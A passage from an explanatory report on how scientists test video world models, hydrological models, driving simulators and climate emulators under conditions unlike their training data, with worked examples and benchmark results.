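A model may also contain information about what is physically possible without using it well. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) used existing clips of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The researchers ran three video models' generation process backwards from each clip to recover the internal states that would have led to it. A simple classifier trained on these states told possible from impossible clips with an average accuracy of about 81 per cent for the best model. The classifier did no better than chance on the compressed videos that the models take as input, so the models' own processing must have made the difference detectable.

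Such models still generate videos that break physical laws. The accuracy figure comes from clips that the researchers supplied, not from the models' own faulty videos, so it does not show that a model detects errors as it generates them. A classifier trained on labelled examples can also pick up information that the generator hardly uses. Esmati and colleagues added noise to different layers of the networks and found that the layers that most affected the output were not the ones where the classifier worked best. They describe their results as correlational.

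Developers might one day use these signals to flag implausible scenes, but a car that stops ten metres too soon may be much harder to detect than an object that vanishes.

### How current models score

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, early 2025) compared generated videos with films of real events such as falling dominoes. The best model scored 29.5 per cent, where 100 per cent means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same event. Models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Models have improved since then, but researchers have also moved to different tests, so earlier and later scores cannot be compared directly.

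Some newer tests check whether a video is consistent with a law, which requires no film of the true outcome. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, place two objects in the same scene. For example, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps and should arrive together. If a and b are the two quantities that should be equal, here the arrival times, the score is

S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

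so arrival times of 2 and 3 seconds give 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the result does not depend on the camera or the frame rate.

The other benchmarks are broader. *Apple-π* (2026) divides mechanics problems into reading the scene, choosing the law and generating the motion. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 40 tasks that also cover light, liquids, melting and magnetism.

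| Benchmark | Video models tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues, September 2026 | 6 | 0.42 out of 1 |
| *Apple-π*, July 2026 | 5 | 0.47 out of 1 overall, 0.32 for the full motion |
| Gao and colleagues, October 2026 | 8 | 58 out of 100 |

All six models tested by Thozhiyoor and colleagues scored about 0.8 on a standard measure of visual quality, but their physics scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. All of them did very badly on the momentum test, in which a ball rolls down a ramp and pushes a block. *PVBench* (2026) also found that some of the best-looking models ranked lower on physics, and that models were weak at mechanics and conservation laws.

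A version of Wan2.2, from the same family as the Wan model in the lamp study, scored highest in *Principia*. General pretraining therefore does not seem to be enough for a model to depict mechanics reliably, even if the model can learn the laws of a particular system from suitable clips.

A low score also does not prove that a model hasn't learned a law. In *Apple-π*, the best video model did worse on scenes that combine several laws, such as a ball rolling down a slope and flying off the end, than on scenes with one law. The ball's speed at the end of the slope is its starting speed in the air, so an error in the roll makes the flight wrong even if the model handles flight correctly. Gao and colleagues give almost no credit to a video whose objects flicker or change identity, so their scores mix visual faults with physical ones.

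### When the random seed decides the physics

People who simulate a hazard usually want to control its conditions, for example by asking for an icy road. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether video models reproduce the physics a user requests. They gave three open models a picture of an object and a description of the conditions, such as gravity on the Moon or on Jupiter. They then calculated the strength of gravity in each generated video from the object's path.

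In one of the models, CogVideoX, the random seed affected gravity far more than the requested value did. With one seed, gravity was about 11.4 metres per second squared whether the request was for 5 or 15. With another seed, it was about 7.1. Neither copying the nearest example nor always using the Earth's gravity can explain this, because gravity would not depend on the seed in either case. Two of the models also made balls bounce almost perfectly, whatever bounciness the request specified.

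The models were older, and the scenes were simple drawings unlike ordinary video. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and physical property, no video contained motion clear enough to measure. Most of the other combinations had too few measurements to rule out a weak response to the request. The finding is therefore a reason to check newer models, but it doesn't show that they all behave this way.

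If a driving simulator had this fault, a hundred generated skids could look suitably varied while the road's friction changed with the random seed. An engineer who had asked for ice would be testing the car on an unknown mixture of surfaces. The results would be useless for estimating a crash rate, and could mislead even if the skids were used only as test scenarios.

### What this means for a depicted accident

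Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. If the car can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. A video model that starts from a single picture might generate motion as if the car were travelling at 16 metres per second. With the same braking, the car would then stop after about 26 metres, short of the pedestrian. A model with the right speed but too much friction, slowing the car by 8 metres per second every second, would stop it after 25 metres. The two videos could look almost the same, although the first has the wrong initial speed and the second has the wrong friction.

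The remedy depends on the error. If the state is wrong, engineers can supply a few seconds of opening video that shows the car's speed. If the friction is wrong, the model may need more training on wet roads, or engineers may have to reject seeds that give the wrong value. If the car gains or loses speed where one generated window meets the next, engineers need to correct how the model carries its state forward. They can look for such errors by tracking the car through the video and calculating its speed and braking at each moment.

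The collision may be the least reliable part, because it depends on contact and is over in an instant. If a model underestimates the change of speed in a crash, as Wan did for the rocking block, the car will keep too much of its speed after hitting a barrier. Injury estimates based on the video will then be too low, because the force on the passengers depends on how abruptly their speed changes.

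These errors are hard to spot by watching the video. A single block sliding down a ramp looks natural at many different speeds, and in *Principia* the mistake became obvious only in comparison with a second block. Automated judges are not much better. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, could tell if clips obeyed the relevant law. The best was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The automated judge in *PhysWeep* gave the highest score to a clip in which the motion dissolved into noise and the lowest to a cleanly tracked fall.

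## How hydrologists test models on conditions unlike those they were fitted to

Hydrologists had to decide how far to trust models outside the conditions they were fitted to long before anyone used neural networks to simulate traffic. A water authority planning a reservoir may need to know how much water a river will carry in a drier climate, but it can fit its model only to past records. If those records include both wet and dry years, hydrologists can fit the model to the wet years and test it on the dry ones.

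Most of these models are conceptual, which means they represent a catchment as a few stores of water, as HBV does. A handful of parameters set the size of the stores and how fast they drain. Hydrologists usually can't measure these parameters directly, so they adjust them until the simulated flow matches the recorded flow. The adjusted values can also compensate for errors in the rainfall data or in the model's structure, and this compensation may stop working when the climate changes.

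A very crude model shows the problem. Suppose its only parameter is the share of rain that reaches the river. In a wet decade with 1,000 millimetres of rain a year, the river carries 250, so the fitted share is 25 per cent. In a dry decade with 800 millimetres, a larger part of the rain evaporates and the river carries only 120, but the model predicts 200. Bias is the error in total volume divided by the observed volume:

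bias = (simulated volume − observed volume) / observed volume

When hydrologists fit the model to the wet decade, it predicts 80 millimetres too much water for the dry decade, which had 120, an error of 67 per cent. If they fit it to the dry decade instead, the share of rainfall that becomes streamflow is 15 per cent, and the model predicts 150 millimetres for the wet decade, which is 40 per cent too little. In both cases, the model perfectly matches the decade it was fitted to.

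### Klemeš's four tests

*Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) sets out four tests and bases the choice among them on how difficult the task is.

In a split-sample test, hydrologists fit the model to one part of a river's record, such as 1970 to 1984, and test it on another, such as 1985 to 1999. A pass supports using the model on the same river while the climate stays much the same, for example to fill gaps in the flow record.

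In a proxy-basin test, hydrologists fit the model to one catchment and run it on a neighbouring one, using the neighbour's flow record only to check the result. A pass supports using the model on similar nearby rivers that have no flow gauge.

In a differential split-sample test, hydrologists fit a model to one period of a river's record and test it on a period with different conditions. If planners expect a drier climate, the hydrologists fit the model to a wet period and test it on a dry one. For a wetter climate, they do the reverse. Passing supports using the model for a change in that direction, as long as the change is no larger than the difference between the two periods.

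The proxy-basin differential split-sample test checks a model in a different place and under different conditions from those it was fitted to. For example, hydrologists fit the model to a wet period in one catchment and test it on a dry period in another. A pass supports predictions for an ungauged river in a changing climate. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996) uses this test in a scheme that matches tests to catchments with and without gauges, under stable and changing climates.

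Klemeš called the power of the tests "rather modest". They only compare simulated flow with observed flow, so passing all of them is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate for its purpose.

### Every pairing of ten-year periods

The result of a differential test can depend on which periods the hydrologist picks. The driest period may not be the warmest, and two or three hand-picked periods give little evidence about which difference matters. In *Combining split-sample testing and hidden Markov modelling*, Guilpart, Espanmanesh and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model of switches between wet and dry regimes to divide the Senegal River record. This gave them more contrasting periods than the usual tests, which look for a single change point.

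In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) tested three conceptual models, with four to seven parameters each, on 216 catchments in south-eastern Australia, where rainfall varies a great deal from decade to decade. They fitted each model to every ten-year window in a catchment's record, moving the window one year at a time, and tested it on every other window that did not overlap. Most catchments had 156 such tests. They checked which differences in climate went with larger errors only after running the tests.

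They also needed a score that they could compare across wet and dry periods. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is unsuitable for this. Its formula is

NSE = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

so the score depends on how much the river varies as well as on the model's errors. Suppose a model's squared errors average 4 in both a wet and a dry period. If the variance of the flow is 20 in the wet period and 8 in the dry one, the model scores 0.8 and 0.5, although its errors are equally large.

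Coron and colleagues instead compared each transferred model with the same model fitted to the test period itself:

extra error = (error when fitted elsewhere / error when fitted to the test period) − 1

A value of 0.2 means that the error is 20 per cent larger with parameters fitted to another period than with parameters fitted to the test period. The latter version is the control, like the network trained with strong cyclones included. The error combined the bias with the typical error in the square root of the flow. Using the square root keeps a few floods from dominating the result.

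| Model | Parameters | Extra error with similar rainfall | Extra error when the fitting period was 15 per cent wetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18 per cent | 30 per cent |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18 per cent | 40 per cent |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |

(Approximate typical values, from Coron and colleagues.)

Even when average rainfall was unchanged, testing models on new years increased the error by almost a fifth. A difference in rainfall increased it further, especially when models fitted to wet years were tested on dry ones rather than the reverse. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect on the combined error, probably because water rather than heat limits evaporation in this region.

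The bias had the same direction as in the crude model above. Models fitted to wetter periods overestimated water in drier ones, and models fitted to drier periods underestimated it in wetter ones. When rainfall differed by 10 to 20 per cent and potential evaporation by 1 to 2 per cent, the bias averaged about 20 per cent, which is large enough to matter to a city deciding whether it needs a desalination plant.

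Vaze and colleagues had earlier studied 61 catchments in the same part of Australia and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that fitted models remain acceptable if rainfall is at most 15 per cent lower or 20 per cent higher than in the fitting period. But Coron and colleagues found large differences between catchments. The extra error hardly changed with rainfall on the Rose River but changed a lot on Pranjip Creek, where the simulations, ranked from too wet to too dry, fell in almost the same order as their fitting periods ranked by climate. They could not find a catchment property that predicted which rivers would behave like Pranjip Creek, so planners have to run the test on the river they are planning for.

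They noticed that the worst cases were rivers that receive little of the rain falling in their basins. This may be partly because a small error in evaporation is large relative to such a river's flow. If 800 millimetres of rain fall and 120 reach the river, 680 evaporate. A 5 per cent error in the evaporation is then 34 millimetres, or 28 per cent of the river's flow.

### Looking for errors that drift with the climate

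Hydrologists can refit a four-parameter model to every ten-year window, but this is impractical for a complex model that experts adjust by hand and impossible for a model with no fitted parameters. In *Technical note*, Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed the robustness assessment test, which requires only one long simulation from a finished model.

The hydrologist calculates the model's bias for each year and checks whether it rises or falls with that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity index (rainfall divided by potential evaporation). Suppose a model predicts 10 per cent too much water in dry years and 10 per cent too little in wet ones. Its overall bias may be close to zero, but its predictions for a permanently drier climate are likely to be too high.

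Nicolle and colleagues applied the test to GR4J in 21 French catchments with records from 1974 to 2020. They counted a link as significant if a rank correlation at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Yearly bias was linked to | Catchments |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 6 |
| Temperature only | 3 |
| Temperature and humidity index | 5 |
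| Rainfall and humidity index | 5 |
| All three | 2 |

The 21 catchments and three climate variables gave 63 possible links. About three should look significant by chance, but the table contains 29, so most of the drift is probably real. The test also gave trends very similar to those from the method of Coron and colleagues, with much less computation.

This test is milder than the one Coron and colleagues used, though, because it compares single years with the average of the whole record, whereas they could compare the wettest decade with the driest. It also reuses the years to which the hydrologists fitted the model. Nicolle and colleagues found that one year has little influence on the fit if the record is long, and they advise against using the test with less than 20 years of data.

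A link between bias and climate may not come from a fault in the model. Temperatures have risen throughout the record, so anything else that changed over the same decades, such as a new reservoir or a replaced rain gauge, can look like an effect of warming. A flawed model can also pass because the past climate varied too little to expose its weakness, or because the weakness depends on something nobody checked, such as rainfall intensity. Nicolle and colleagues therefore treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient for using a model in climate studies. They also advise against subtracting the drift from the predictions, because a trend within past conditions may not stay linear outside them.

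### When a failure is the fault of the fitting

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) argue in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* that a model that fails a differential test can often still represent the new conditions. The test examines only the parameter set that best fitted the first period. Another set might fit that period almost as well and also work in the second.

They looked for such sets in 86 Australian catchments with five conceptual models, which gave 430 combinations. In each catchment, they separated the driest seven consecutive years from the rest of the record. They scored the models with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, because they had found simulations with a high Nash–Sutcliffe score and a large bias. Its formula is

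KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

where r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations and β is the ratio of their means. A perfect simulation scores 1. One with a correlation of 0.95 and the right variability but 30 per cent too much water scores about 0.70.

Fowler and colleagues first ran the ordinary differential test. They then used a search algorithm to find the best compromises between the two periods, meaning parameter sets for which a better score in one period would require a worse score in the other. The Rocky River on Kangaroo Island shows what the ordinary test can miss:

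| Parameters of the IHACRES model | Score in the other years | Score in the dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the other years | 0.835 | 0.581 |
| Best fit to the dry years | 0.621 | 0.833 |
| Several compromises | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |

(Results from Fowler and colleagues.)

Accepting a score a few hundredths lower in one period raises the model's score by more than 0.2 in the other. Of the 430 combinations, 282 failed the ordinary test when passing required a score above 0.7 in both periods, but the search found a parameter set that passed for 155 of them. When the threshold was 0.8, 347 failed, and the search found a passing set for 120.

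The ordinary test can also miss improvements. Other researchers had modified GR4J to cope better with long droughts. On the Rocky River, the original and modified versions did about equally well in the ordinary test, but the modified one offered better compromises. A developer who relied on the ordinary test might have rejected the modification.

The search used flows from the dry years to find parameters for those same years, which no forecaster could do. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent test period, so some of the compromises might fail in another drought. A model could also score well in both periods even if its bias drifted from decade to decade. The researchers do not recommend the search as a way to fit models, and they still consider split-sample testing essential.

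Their objection changes what a failure means, but a water authority should still take the failure seriously. The authority will use the model with the parameters that its own fitting method finds, and the test has shown that this combination does badly in dry years. The model's developers can't tell from the failure whether to change the equations or the fitting. In *Simulating Runoff Under Changing Climatic Conditions*, Fowler, Coxon and colleagues (2018) say this uncertainty is part of the reason almost no recent studies propose new or improved model structures.

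One remedy is to include the extreme years when fitting, but testing then provides no evidence about how the model performs outside the range it was fitted to. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) describes a method that always puts the wettest and driest years of a 20-year record into the training set and the next most extreme pair into the test set. The model learns from the widest possible range of annual flows, but every test year falls within that range.

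Including extreme conditions in the fitting data may not help much either. Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021), in *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient*, studied 155 catchments in the state of Victoria that experienced the Millennium Drought of 1997 to 2009. They fitted five conceptual models to the years before the drought, then refitted them with the drought years added, which made up about 29 per cent of the data. The typical Kling–Gupta score during the drought rose by only 0.012 on average, even though the models had now been fitted to those years. This closed about 2 per cent of the gap between the models fitted to the pre-drought years and those fitted to the drought alone.

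One explanation is that the fitting method gives too little weight to dry years, as the results of Fowler and colleagues suggest. Another is that the catchments changed. In two thirds of them, the relationship between rain and river flow shifted during the drought, and only half of those had recovered ten years later. A conceptual model with fixed parameters may not be able to represent a river both before and after such a shift.

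### Conceptual models and neural networks under the same test

Neural networks have many parameters, so they could in principle learn separate behaviour for wet and dry conditions, which a conceptual model with few parameters may be unable to do. Behfar, Booij and Nourani (2024), in *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change*, compared two conceptual models, an older type of AI model and a deep-learning model under both the simple and the differential split-sample test. Both the conceptual and the AI models captured how rivers respond to rain, but the conceptual models did better in the differential test. Combining the two conceptual models with the older AI model improved performance in the test periods by up to 35 per cent.

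This result favours written equations when the climate changes, but it comes from one comparison of four models. More physical detail does not always help. Fowler and colleagues cite tests by Refsgaard and Knudsen in Zimbabwe, where more complex models performed no better than simpler ones when the climate changed.

*EvoBench* (2026) compares newer networks on American rivers. It is an ordinary split-sample test, with training on 1986 to 2010 and testing on 2011 to 2022, but it also reports dry years and peak days separately. Every model scored worse in dry years. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the largest gap, with a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.55 in wet years and 0.41 in dry ones. Some of this gap may come from the score itself, because the same errors lower it more when a river's flow varies less, as it usually does in dry years.

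On the 1 per cent of days with the highest flows, the LSTM's predictions were 34 per cent too low and the Transformer's 27 per cent too low, compared with 13 per cent for the physics-based National Water Model. The LSTM still had the better overall Nash–Sutcliffe score. The National Water Model's developers may have fitted it to some of the test years, which would have given it an unfair advantage. But one would also expect networks with a ceiling on their output to underestimate peaks.

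A differential test is harder to set up for a network trained on many rivers, because the network can still learn about dry conditions from rivers in drier places. To rule out translocation, researchers have to remove dry conditions from the training data for every river, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones across all regions.

### The four tests for a driving simulator

Klemeš's scheme can be applied to a world model for driving by replacing catchments with cities and climate with road conditions. In each test below, the simulator receives a few seconds of video recorded before the driver brakes, along with the driver's recorded commands, and has to predict where the car stops.

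| Test | Training clips | Test clips | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Dry roads in city A | New clips of dry roads in city A | Simulating ordinary braking in city A |
| Proxy-basin | Dry roads in city A | Dry roads in city B | Simulating ordinary braking in a similar city without local recordings |
| Differential split-sample | Dry roads in city A | Icy roads in city A | Simulating icy roads in city A without icy training clips |
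| Proxy-basin differential | Dry roads in city A | Icy roads in city B | Simulating icy roads in a similar city, with neither ice nor that city in the training clips |

The developers should write down the pass criterion before they train anything. For all four tests, it could require the average stopping distance to be within 10 per cent of the recorded one, and no more than one stop in 20 to be over 20 per cent too short. The second condition is needed because a stop that is too short can hide a collision. The limits should be fixed in advance because the result depends on them. When Fowler and colleagues raised their limit from 0.7 to 0.8, the number of failures rose from 282 to 347.

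Suppose a braking car slows by 5 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 1 on ice. From 10 metres per second, it stops after 10 metres on the dry road and 50 on ice. A simulator that has learned only the dry-road rate will pass split-sample and proxy-basin tests on dry roads without error. On ice, it will still predict 10 metres, which is 80 per cent too short. Testing in more cities would not reveal this fault if all the roads were dry.

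Coron and colleagues never tested a hydrological model on years that overlapped with its fitting period. Likewise, clips from a single drive should not appear in both the training and test sets. A second simulator trained with icy clips from other drives would serve as a control. If both simulators fail, the problem could still be the training method rather than the network's design, as Fowler and colleagues found with conceptual models.

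Pretraining poses a bigger problem than any in the hydrologists' version of the test, because the pretraining videos probably include cars sliding on ice. If they do, the differential test measures whether the simulator can apply that footage to the company's cars, which is useful to know but isn't evidence about a hazard missing from all its data. To get that evidence, developers have to train a model from scratch on data they have screened for ice.

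If retraining costs too much, developers can adapt the robustness assessment test by running the finished simulator on many recorded drives and checking whether the error in stopping distance drifts with temperature, rain or darkness. A simulator whose stopping distances fall further below the real ones as the road gets wetter is likely to do worse on ice. These drives must be absent from the training data, because a large network may be able to memorise individual clips. Nicolle and colleagues could reuse their fitting years because a model with four parameters cannot memorise one year out of 47.

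Developers can run these tests for icy roads because they are common enough to record. For a car in a tornado, the closest recorded conditions might be strong crosswinds. Developers could train the simulator on clips from calm days and test it on clips from windy ones, but a pass would support using it only up to about the strongest wind in the test clips.

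## How climate models are tested when the future cannot be observed

A differential split-sample test needs a recorded period that resembles the conditions of interest, such as a dry decade. No thermometer record covers a world 3 degrees warmer, so climate scientists use three substitutes. They compare old projections with what happened later, simulate ancient climates, and treat one simulator as the real world to test how well another method predicts its future.

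### Old projections and what followed

Scientists have published projections of global warming since about 1970, so researchers can now check the early ones against the warming that followed. This is a stricter test than a hindcast, in which a model simulates years that have already happened, because developers may have used those years to adjust the model's parameters.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that occurred up to 2017. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

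A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its developers assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues related the warming to the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They calculated

implied response = 3.7 · ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the warming in degrees, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from a forcing of 1.5, but the forcing rose by only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6. The projection was 50 per cent too warm, yet the implied response is 2.2 degrees in both cases, so the error came from the assumed emissions.

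In the best-known early projection, which James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, the most plausible scenario had about 54 per cent too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than actual forcing. That leaves about a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. With forcing corrected in this way, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

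Correcting for forcing can also count against a model. One projection from 1970 got the warming right but implied too strong a response to forcing. Several models of that decade assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the time the ocean takes to warm. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors partly cancelled, as Oreskes and colleagues warned can happen, and comparing temperatures alone would not have revealed either.

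RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for global average temperature, the only quantity compared, but the results provide little evidence about regional rainfall or storms. Passing is also weak evidence when the projection is short, because natural variability makes its confidence interval wide. The correction also assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. In another of Hansen's scenarios, forcing stopped rising in 2000 but the simulated world kept warming. That scenario therefore failed after the correction, although it came from the same model.

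Learned climate emulators are too new to have a record like this. Their developers could start one by publishing predictions from a fixed version, then rerunning it later with the conditions that actually occurred.

### Ancient climates

The Earth has been much colder and much warmer than at any time since people began measuring temperature. Scientists reconstruct these climates from indirect evidence such as ice cores and sediments. They can run a model with the greenhouse gases, ice sheets and orbit of the time and compare the results with the reconstruction. Developers fit models mainly to recent observations, so ancient climates test them on conditions outside that data. But the evidence is patchy and uncertain, so a mismatch may come from the reconstruction rather than the model.

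An ocean emulator needs complete maps of winds, heat and sunlight as inputs, and sediment cores cannot supply them. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, therefore tested an emulator on a simulated ancient climate. Their experiment is also a perfect-model test. In such a test, researchers treat one simulator's output as reality, train a method on part of it, such as the simulator's past, and compare the method's predictions with an unseen part, such as the simulator's future. The simulator's output gives them the correct answer for every place and time.

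### An ocean emulator in the mid-Holocene

Subel and Zanna trained their emulator on 3,500 simulated months from CESM2, a physics-based climate model, with greenhouse gases and Earth's orbit set to pre-industrial conditions. The emulator predicts the ocean's temperature and salinity one month ahead from their current values and the wind, heat and sunlight at the surface. They then gave it surface conditions from a CESM2 simulation of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit changed the seasons.

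The mid-Holocene was a deliberately mild test of the emulator. In every region, at most 0.01 per cent of mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities were outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation of global warming. The emulator mostly had to produce familiar values in new patterns, which is closer to recombination than to magnitude extrapolation.

The emulator did fairly well near the surface. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, its change in the seasons had nearly the right pattern, with a correlation of 0.87, but was about a third too small. Subel and Zanna compared it with a second network of the same design that received the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean. That network's correlation was only 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves. On another measure, the change in the underwater pattern of strong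 El Niños, the emulator scored 0.89 and the second network 0.88. Surface conditions alone were enough for a score this high, which without the comparison would have looked like evidence that the emulator had learned ocean dynamics.

The emulator failed in the ocean interior, where small imbalances in heat build up slowly and cool much of the water. Its map of the temperature change between 200 and 1,000 metres had a correlation of 0.01 with the correct one. Subel and Zanna suggest that the emulator may have learned to follow the atmosphere and neglect the ocean's own slow changes, because it always received the atmosphere's behaviour as an input during training. Consistent with this, its separate responses to wind, heat and sunlight added up almost exactly to its full response, as if the three hardly interacted in the ocean.

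They also compared versions of the emulator saved at different stages of training. Developers often keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data from the training climate. Most versions had errors between 0.18 and 0.36 degrees, but their responses to the mid-Holocene varied widely. Lower error did not reliably go with a better response, and in the Atlantic, whether it went with a better or worse one differed between training runs. In the Pacific, the average correlation with the correct response fell from between about 0.4 and 0.7 earlier in training to 0.21 in one run and 0.12 in another late in training.

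Subel and Zanna noticed this decline in the mid-Holocene results, so they reported an earlier version. The scores above therefore somewhat overstate performance, because a developer preparing for an unknown climate could not choose a version this way.

### A warmer storm over the Oroville Dam

In February 2017, an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of very moist air) contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam in California, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) simulated the same storm in a warmer world by adding the warming expected by the late 21st century under high emissions to the starting temperatures and running four weather emulators trained on ERA5. A physics-based model, MPAS-A, stood in for observations.

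In MPAS-A, the added warming persisted over most of the region throughout the storm, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lost part of it. FourCastNet, and especially its successor SFNO, lost almost all of it within 24 hours, much as FourCastNet had shifted severe cyclones back towards pressures typical of its training data.

Part of the problem was that the researchers had raised the temperatures in the starting state of these runs without raising the pressure surfaces to match. Warm air expands, so a given pressure occurs higher up in a warmer atmosphere. When they adjusted the heights too, SFNO kept much more of the warming and came close to MPAS-A's pattern, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather got worse. SFNO had apparently relied heavily on the heights to work out the temperature. The same emulator could therefore perform very poorly or fairly well depending on how the researchers prepared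 its input.

The size of the temperature change also mattered. From the pre-industrial version of the storm to the present one, a smaller change, all the emulators except SFNO gave increases in moisture over the dam similar to MPAS-A's 5 to 6 per cent. For the late-century storm, their increases were too small. These results come from a single storm, and Baño-Medina and colleagues caution that MPAS-A's own response to warming is uncertain.

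### Causes that always move together

Perfect-model tests can also help researchers repair an emulator, because researchers can rerun the reference simulator under any conditions. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, repaired ACE, an emulator of the physics-based model SHiELD, in this way. One earlier version of ACE predicted that the land would cool if the sea warmed evenly. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, another version jumped almost at once to the final, much warmer climate, without the energy needed for that warming. In both versions' training data, sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together.

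A simplified calculation shows how this can produce such a strange result. Suppose that

land warming = 1.2s + 0.3c

where s is the warming of the sea in degrees and c is the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled. If the sea warms by 3 degrees per doubling in all the training data, then c = s/3 and the data show only that land warming is 1.3s. The formula −0.5s + 5.4c fits those data just as perfectly. But if the sea warms by 4 degrees while carbon dioxide stays the same, the true formula gives 4.8 degrees of warming over land and the other gives 2 degrees of cooling. More data of the same kind cannot reveal which formula is right.

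Clark and colleagues therefore ran nine new five-year simulations in SHiELD, in which the sea warmed steadily by 1 degree a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days. After training on a mixture of these and older simulations, ACE reproduced SHiELD's behaviour in both cases where it had failed. It needed about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either earlier version, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. The researchers could fix ACE because they knew which two causes to separate and had a simulator that could do it.

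### Eight AI climate models and a warmer sea

The historical record contains only combinations of causes that have already occurred. In AIMIP Phase 1, Henn and colleagues examined how models trained only on ERA5 perform given this limitation. They gave each model the observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 2024 and had it simulate the atmosphere above them, including ten years after its training period.

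Most of the models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on ERA5, the same data used for scoring. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño. But many underestimated the long-term warming.

Henn and colleagues then warmed the sea by 4 degrees everywhere. Scientists expect the air over land to warm more than the air over the sea, based on both physics-based models and theory.

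| Models | Air over the sea | Air over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Warmed about as much as the sea | Warmed more |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warmed | Warmed, but without the extra warming expected over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Warmed too little | Cooled |

(Results from Henn and colleagues. The eighth model is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

Physical knowledge can rule out some answers even though no observations exist. None of the models had a carbon dioxide input, so confusing one with sea temperature cannot explain the cooling here. The way developers supplied the sea temperatures may be part of the explanation. DLESyM needs a sea temperature at every point on the globe, so its developers filled in the continents from the surrounding seas. In this test they warmed those values too, which may have helped the model warm the land. But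 Henn and colleagues found that differences in how the models received sea temperatures do not fully account for the results.

The three models that cooled the land also captured the extra warming of the held-out decade, 2015 to 2024, least accurately, which could have served as a warning. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests checking whether a model follows a trend as well as whether its average error is small.

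Checking how much the models disagreed would have given no such warning. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured the variance between five of the models in monthly land temperature, with each model's temperatures taken relative to its own average. The variance was 0.73 in the training period and 0.69 in the held-out decade, but 1.42 with the sea 2 degrees warmer, though the last figure is uncertain and could be as low as 0.78.

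### Fidelity to a simulator is not fidelity to the Earth

An emulator's error in predicting the real world has two parts:

emulator − Earth = (emulator − reference) + (reference − Earth)

A perfect-model test measures only how closely an emulator matches its reference simulator. If the emulator is within 0.2 degrees of the simulator, and the simulator is wrong by 1.5 degrees, the emulator is wrong by at least 1.3. Beucler and colleagues make the same point about tests on held-out simulations, and add that nobody can verify physics-based models in unobserved climates either. Researchers can repeat the perfect-model test with several reference simulators, but this does not remove errors that the simulators share.

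An emulator's failure to follow a simulator is more informative than its success. If it fails even with complete and consistent training data from the simulator, it is unlikely to do better with the patchier record of the real world. Success is weaker evidence because the simulator itself may be wrong. In driving, for example, if a physics-based simulator has the wrong formula for tyres on ice, a world model trained on it could match its skids perfectly and still mispredict where a real car would stop.

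### Why physics-based models still earn some trust

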